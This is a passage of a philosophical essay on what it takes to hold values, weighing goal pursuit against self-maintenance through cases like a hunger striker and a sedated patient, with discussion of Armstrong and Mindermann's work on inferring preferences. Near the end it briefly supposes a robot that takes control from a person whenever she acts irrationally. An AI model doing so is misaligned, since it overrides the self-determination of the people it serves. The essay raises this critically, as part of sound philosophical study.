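The goal-pursuit criterion has no difficulty with self-sacrifice, because a utility function can assign any number to any outcome. Suppose the prisoner gives the new law a value of 100 and her own survival a value of 60. Without the strike, the law has a 10 per cent chance and she is sure to live. With the strike, the law has a 50 per cent chance and she has an 80 per cent chance of living. Then

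- no strike: 0.1 × 100 + 1 × 60 = 70
- strike: 0.5 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 98

so refusing food is the better choice by her own lights. A bequest works in the same way, since nothing in the mathematics requires the chooser to exist when the outcome arrives. The old woman would also pass the causal test that Kenton and colleagues proposed. If she learned that the charity running the reserve planned to build a golf course, she would change her will.

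The same test excludes tremors, which would continue unchanged if shaking had different effects. Compulsions are harder to exclude. If the landlord moved the lock to the other side of the door, the man would check it there just as reliably, so his checking looks like the skilful pursuit of a goal.

Decision theorists can call the compulsion an error, but then they need a way to tell errors from values. People make many errors, some of them systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Nobody thinks that people value chocolate more because their social security number is high, so an investigator has to subtract the bias to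 find out what they really want, and that requires an independent estimate of its size.

### One record and opposite values

In inverse reinforcement learning, computer scientists try to work out what someone wants from what she does. They look for the rewards that would explain her behaviour, usually by assuming that she chooses well apart from some random noise.

Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents her preferences, and a planner p, which turns preferences into behaviour and includes all her biases. If π is her policy, then a pair of p and R fits her behaviour when

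p(R) = π

An invented example shows how little this settles. On each of ten evenings, Mia could either phone her mother or watch television. She phoned on the five evenings when she was rested and watched television on the five when she was tired. At least four explanations fit:

| What Mia values | Rested evenings | Tired evenings | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoning more than television | She does what she values. | Tiredness gets the better of her. | 5 |
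| Television more than phoning | Guilt gets the better of her. | She does what she values. | 5 |
| Phoning when rested, television when tired | She does what she values. | She does what she values. | 0 |
| Neither | She follows a routine. | She follows a routine. | None possible |

The top two rows attribute opposite values to Mia. We get from one to the other by reversing the sign of every reward and also reversing the planner, so that it gets right whatever it used to get wrong. The two reversals cancel out, so both rows predict the same behaviour every evening, and watching Mia for another year would not help us choose between them. Asking her would not help either, because if she says that she wishes she had phoned more often, she may be expressing either a value or guilt.

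Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this problem is general. For any behaviour and any preferences, some planner would turn those preferences into that behaviour, even if only by ignoring the preferences and producing the behaviour regardless. Mistakes about a person's preferences can be harmful. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that an assistant that knows nothing about a person's preferences cannot protect her from a bad outcome. Whatever the assistant does, under some reward function it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose.

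Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by program length, as in one version of Orseau and colleagues' test. By this measure, an explanation and its opposite are about equally simple, because a program needs only a few extra instructions to turn one into the other. The explanations in the bottom two rows of the table are close to the simplest possible, since they add almost nothing to a record of what Mia does. A preference for simplicity therefore tends to favour explanations in which people never make mistakes or don't want anything.

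The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could rig a language to give any favoured explanation a very short program. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most of us would accept is considerably more complex than the trivial ones. They offer this as a conjecture, since nobody has defined that explanation precisely enough to prove anything about it.

Later researchers have made progress by adding assumptions. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study people who choose badly at first but improve with practice. They prove that some methods can learn such a person's preferences under certain conditions, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases. This would help with Mia if her mistakes faded over time, but many biases do not fade. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement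 Learning* (2026) reports that an investigator can identify rewards exactly if she already knows some way of behaving whose expected reward is zero in every situation, which means she must already know something about what the person values.

For many practical purposes, none of this matters. Inverse reinforcement learning has been very successful at predicting how vehicles will move, and a self-driving car doesn't need to know whether the driver ahead truly wants to turn left. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) likewise examines what range of actions a system might take when its past behaviour doesn't fully reveal its model of the world. A good prediction can be enough for a goal-pursuit theorist who only wants to know whether Mia is an agent, but it isn't enough for someone who wants to know what she values.

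People nevertheless judge one another's preferences all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as a mistake. These assumptions vary somewhat. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

Looking inside a person might reduce the uncertainty. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker game in which Alice holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win, having inferred from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The two motives give exactly opposite rewards in this game. If Alice's decision process estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she wants the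 money. If it estimates that chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half, she wants Bob. But to tell these apart, an investigator has to know which part of the process represents the chance of winning, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

Armstrong and Mindermann treat their result as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", which is also a problem for the enactivist account of the protocell's norms. In both traditions, the facts about a system are compatible with opposite evaluations until someone adds a premise about what the system is for or what counts as a failure for it.

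### The sedated patient

Suppose a patient has refused blood transfusions on religious grounds and is now under general anaesthetic. She cannot act, but the refusal is still hers, and the surgeon would wrong her by treating her as if she had no view.

Barandiaran and colleagues do not count a patient undergoing surgery as an agent in that interaction. Her body is still a self-maintaining individual with needs, but if she is losing blood, it needs the transfusion that conflicts with her religious identity. She is doing nothing during the surgery to maintain that identity. An enactivist could say that it survives as a set of dispositions in her brain. It would then resemble the stored files of an OpenLife agent, except that her brain keeps its dispositions only as long as her metabolism maintains the brain.

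The tests for goal pursuit do no better if we apply them only to the period of the operation. The patient can only lie still, so her goal-directedness score would be zero. The tests do better if we include what she would do if she woke up, since Armstrong and Mindermann's policies cover every situation a person might be in.

Their paper includes a model of people whose behaviour someone else has taken over, for example by injecting drugs. It attaches a label to each situation, 0 if the person is following her usual policy and 1 if she is following an imposed one. They designed it for manipulation, but it also fits the patient, whose imposed policy is to lie still. At least two explanations of her behaviour are then available:

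- Her values are the same as before, and the drug has cut the connection between them and her behaviour.
- The drug has given her a new value, lying still, and she is pursuing it with perfect success.

Nearly everyone would accept the first explanation, and the behaviour fits both.

Under either criterion, the patient holds values without currently acting as an agent. A theory of value-holders has to refer to what a person is disposed to do and whatever in her sustains those dispositions. This also removes part of the puzzle about the bequest. The old woman held her value while she was alive, and only its fulfilment comes after her death. If the patient's brain were destroyed, her family might honour her refusal as they would honour a will, but she would no longer be there to hold it.

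### Organisms, persons and intentions

Many philosophers would start from intentions rather than from self-maintenance or goal pursuit. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, compares the enactive account of agency with Donald Davidson's, which requires an agent to have beliefs, desires and intentions. An agent need not weigh her reasons before every action, but she must be able to justify what she does by those reasons if she becomes aware of them. Davidson thought this required language and a grasp of the difference between truth and falsity, and that only human beings therefore qualify.

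This kind of account fits the hard cases fairly well. The hunger striker and the old woman can both say why they acted, and a sedated patient still has her beliefs. As Tomczyk notes, many philosophers also connect autonomy with the ability to evaluate one's own motives. That ability distinguishes the man at the door from someone who takes pride in keeping a house secure. He has a reason for each check, which is to be sure the door is locked, but he judges the whole pattern not worth having. However, the account excludes babies. A one-year-old clearly minds when her mother leaves the room, but she could not give a reason.

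Tomczyk also distinguishes the organism from the person. The unconscious processes that keep a body alive belong to the organism. Writing a book or voting in an election does not directly serve the body, so it makes more sense to attribute these activities to the person, whom Tomczyk treats as a higher-level system of connected mental processes. This view is close to Di Paolo and colleagues' account of the social self, and it explains how the patient's body can need blood while she refuses it.

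Tomczyk favours the enactive account for a different purpose, to decide whether larger systems can be agents. She argues that a person using a computer can form a single agent with it, and that some groups are agents too, because their living members supply the self-maintenance. But she places intention and responsibility in the human being alone. If values also belong to the human being alone, then more systems meet the enactive conditions for agency than hold values. Tomczyk also discusses an example from Fred Cummins, who treats the kitten and the mother who warms it as one system, so that the movement comes from inside the system and the family may count as an agent. It would be odd to say that the family holds values in addition to those of the two cats.

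### Whose values, and which values?

The human case alone cannot show which criterion is essential, because every living person maintains herself and nearly everyone pursues goals. There are three main positions on how the criteria relate to having values.

Under the self-maintenance criterion, a being must maintain itself to hold values, because nothing can matter to a being that has nothing to lose. This explains why a chess engine can play brilliantly without caring about winning. But the criterion offers little guidance on what a healthy person should do with a free afternoon, and it can account for a bequest only by adding identities and invented goals whose content comes from something other than survival.

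The view that **pursuing goals is enough** easily accounts for sacrifice and concern for the future. It also implies that the chess engine values winning, which a defender can accept by saying that the engine's values are very simple. Treating a person as only a planner and a reward function creates a more serious difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot that best served such a person's preferences would take control away from her whenever she was irrational. They admit that their model does not yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination". If Mia valued phoning her mother and only her values mattered, forcing her to phone would be an improvement, but most people would think it wronged her.

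**The two criteria can be combined, with self-maintenance identifying who holds a value and goal pursuit identifying what the value is.** The hunger striker is then a living individual who values the new law. The patient remains the same individual under anaesthetic, and we learn what she values from her earlier choices and what she would choose if awake. The combination fits more of the cases than either criterion alone.

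Self-maintenance can also supply some of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann find missing. One explanation that fits almost anyone's behaviour is that the person wants to be cold and hungry and fails every day. If we assume that living things generally value what keeps them going, this explanation becomes very unlikely, and we can no longer plausibly reverse all of a person's preferences at once. The assumption must allow exceptions, or we would have to treat the hunger strike as a mistake. It also doesn't help much with Mia, because her survival doesn't depend on how she spends her evenings.

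The combined position has to weaken the enactivist idea of ownership, because the old woman's self-maintaining organisation will not suffer if the reserve fails after her death. Her value is hers only in the looser sense of being a disposition of a self-maintaining individual. In that sense, a man's compulsion to check a door is also his, so the combined position still needs something like the capacity to evaluate one's own motives to distinguish values from compulsions.

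The criterion also has to identify the right individual. The prisoner's cells maintain themselves, as does her body, and perhaps her political movement does too. Self-maintenance narrows the candidates, but we pick out the prisoner and not her liver cells because she is the one who can care about the law.
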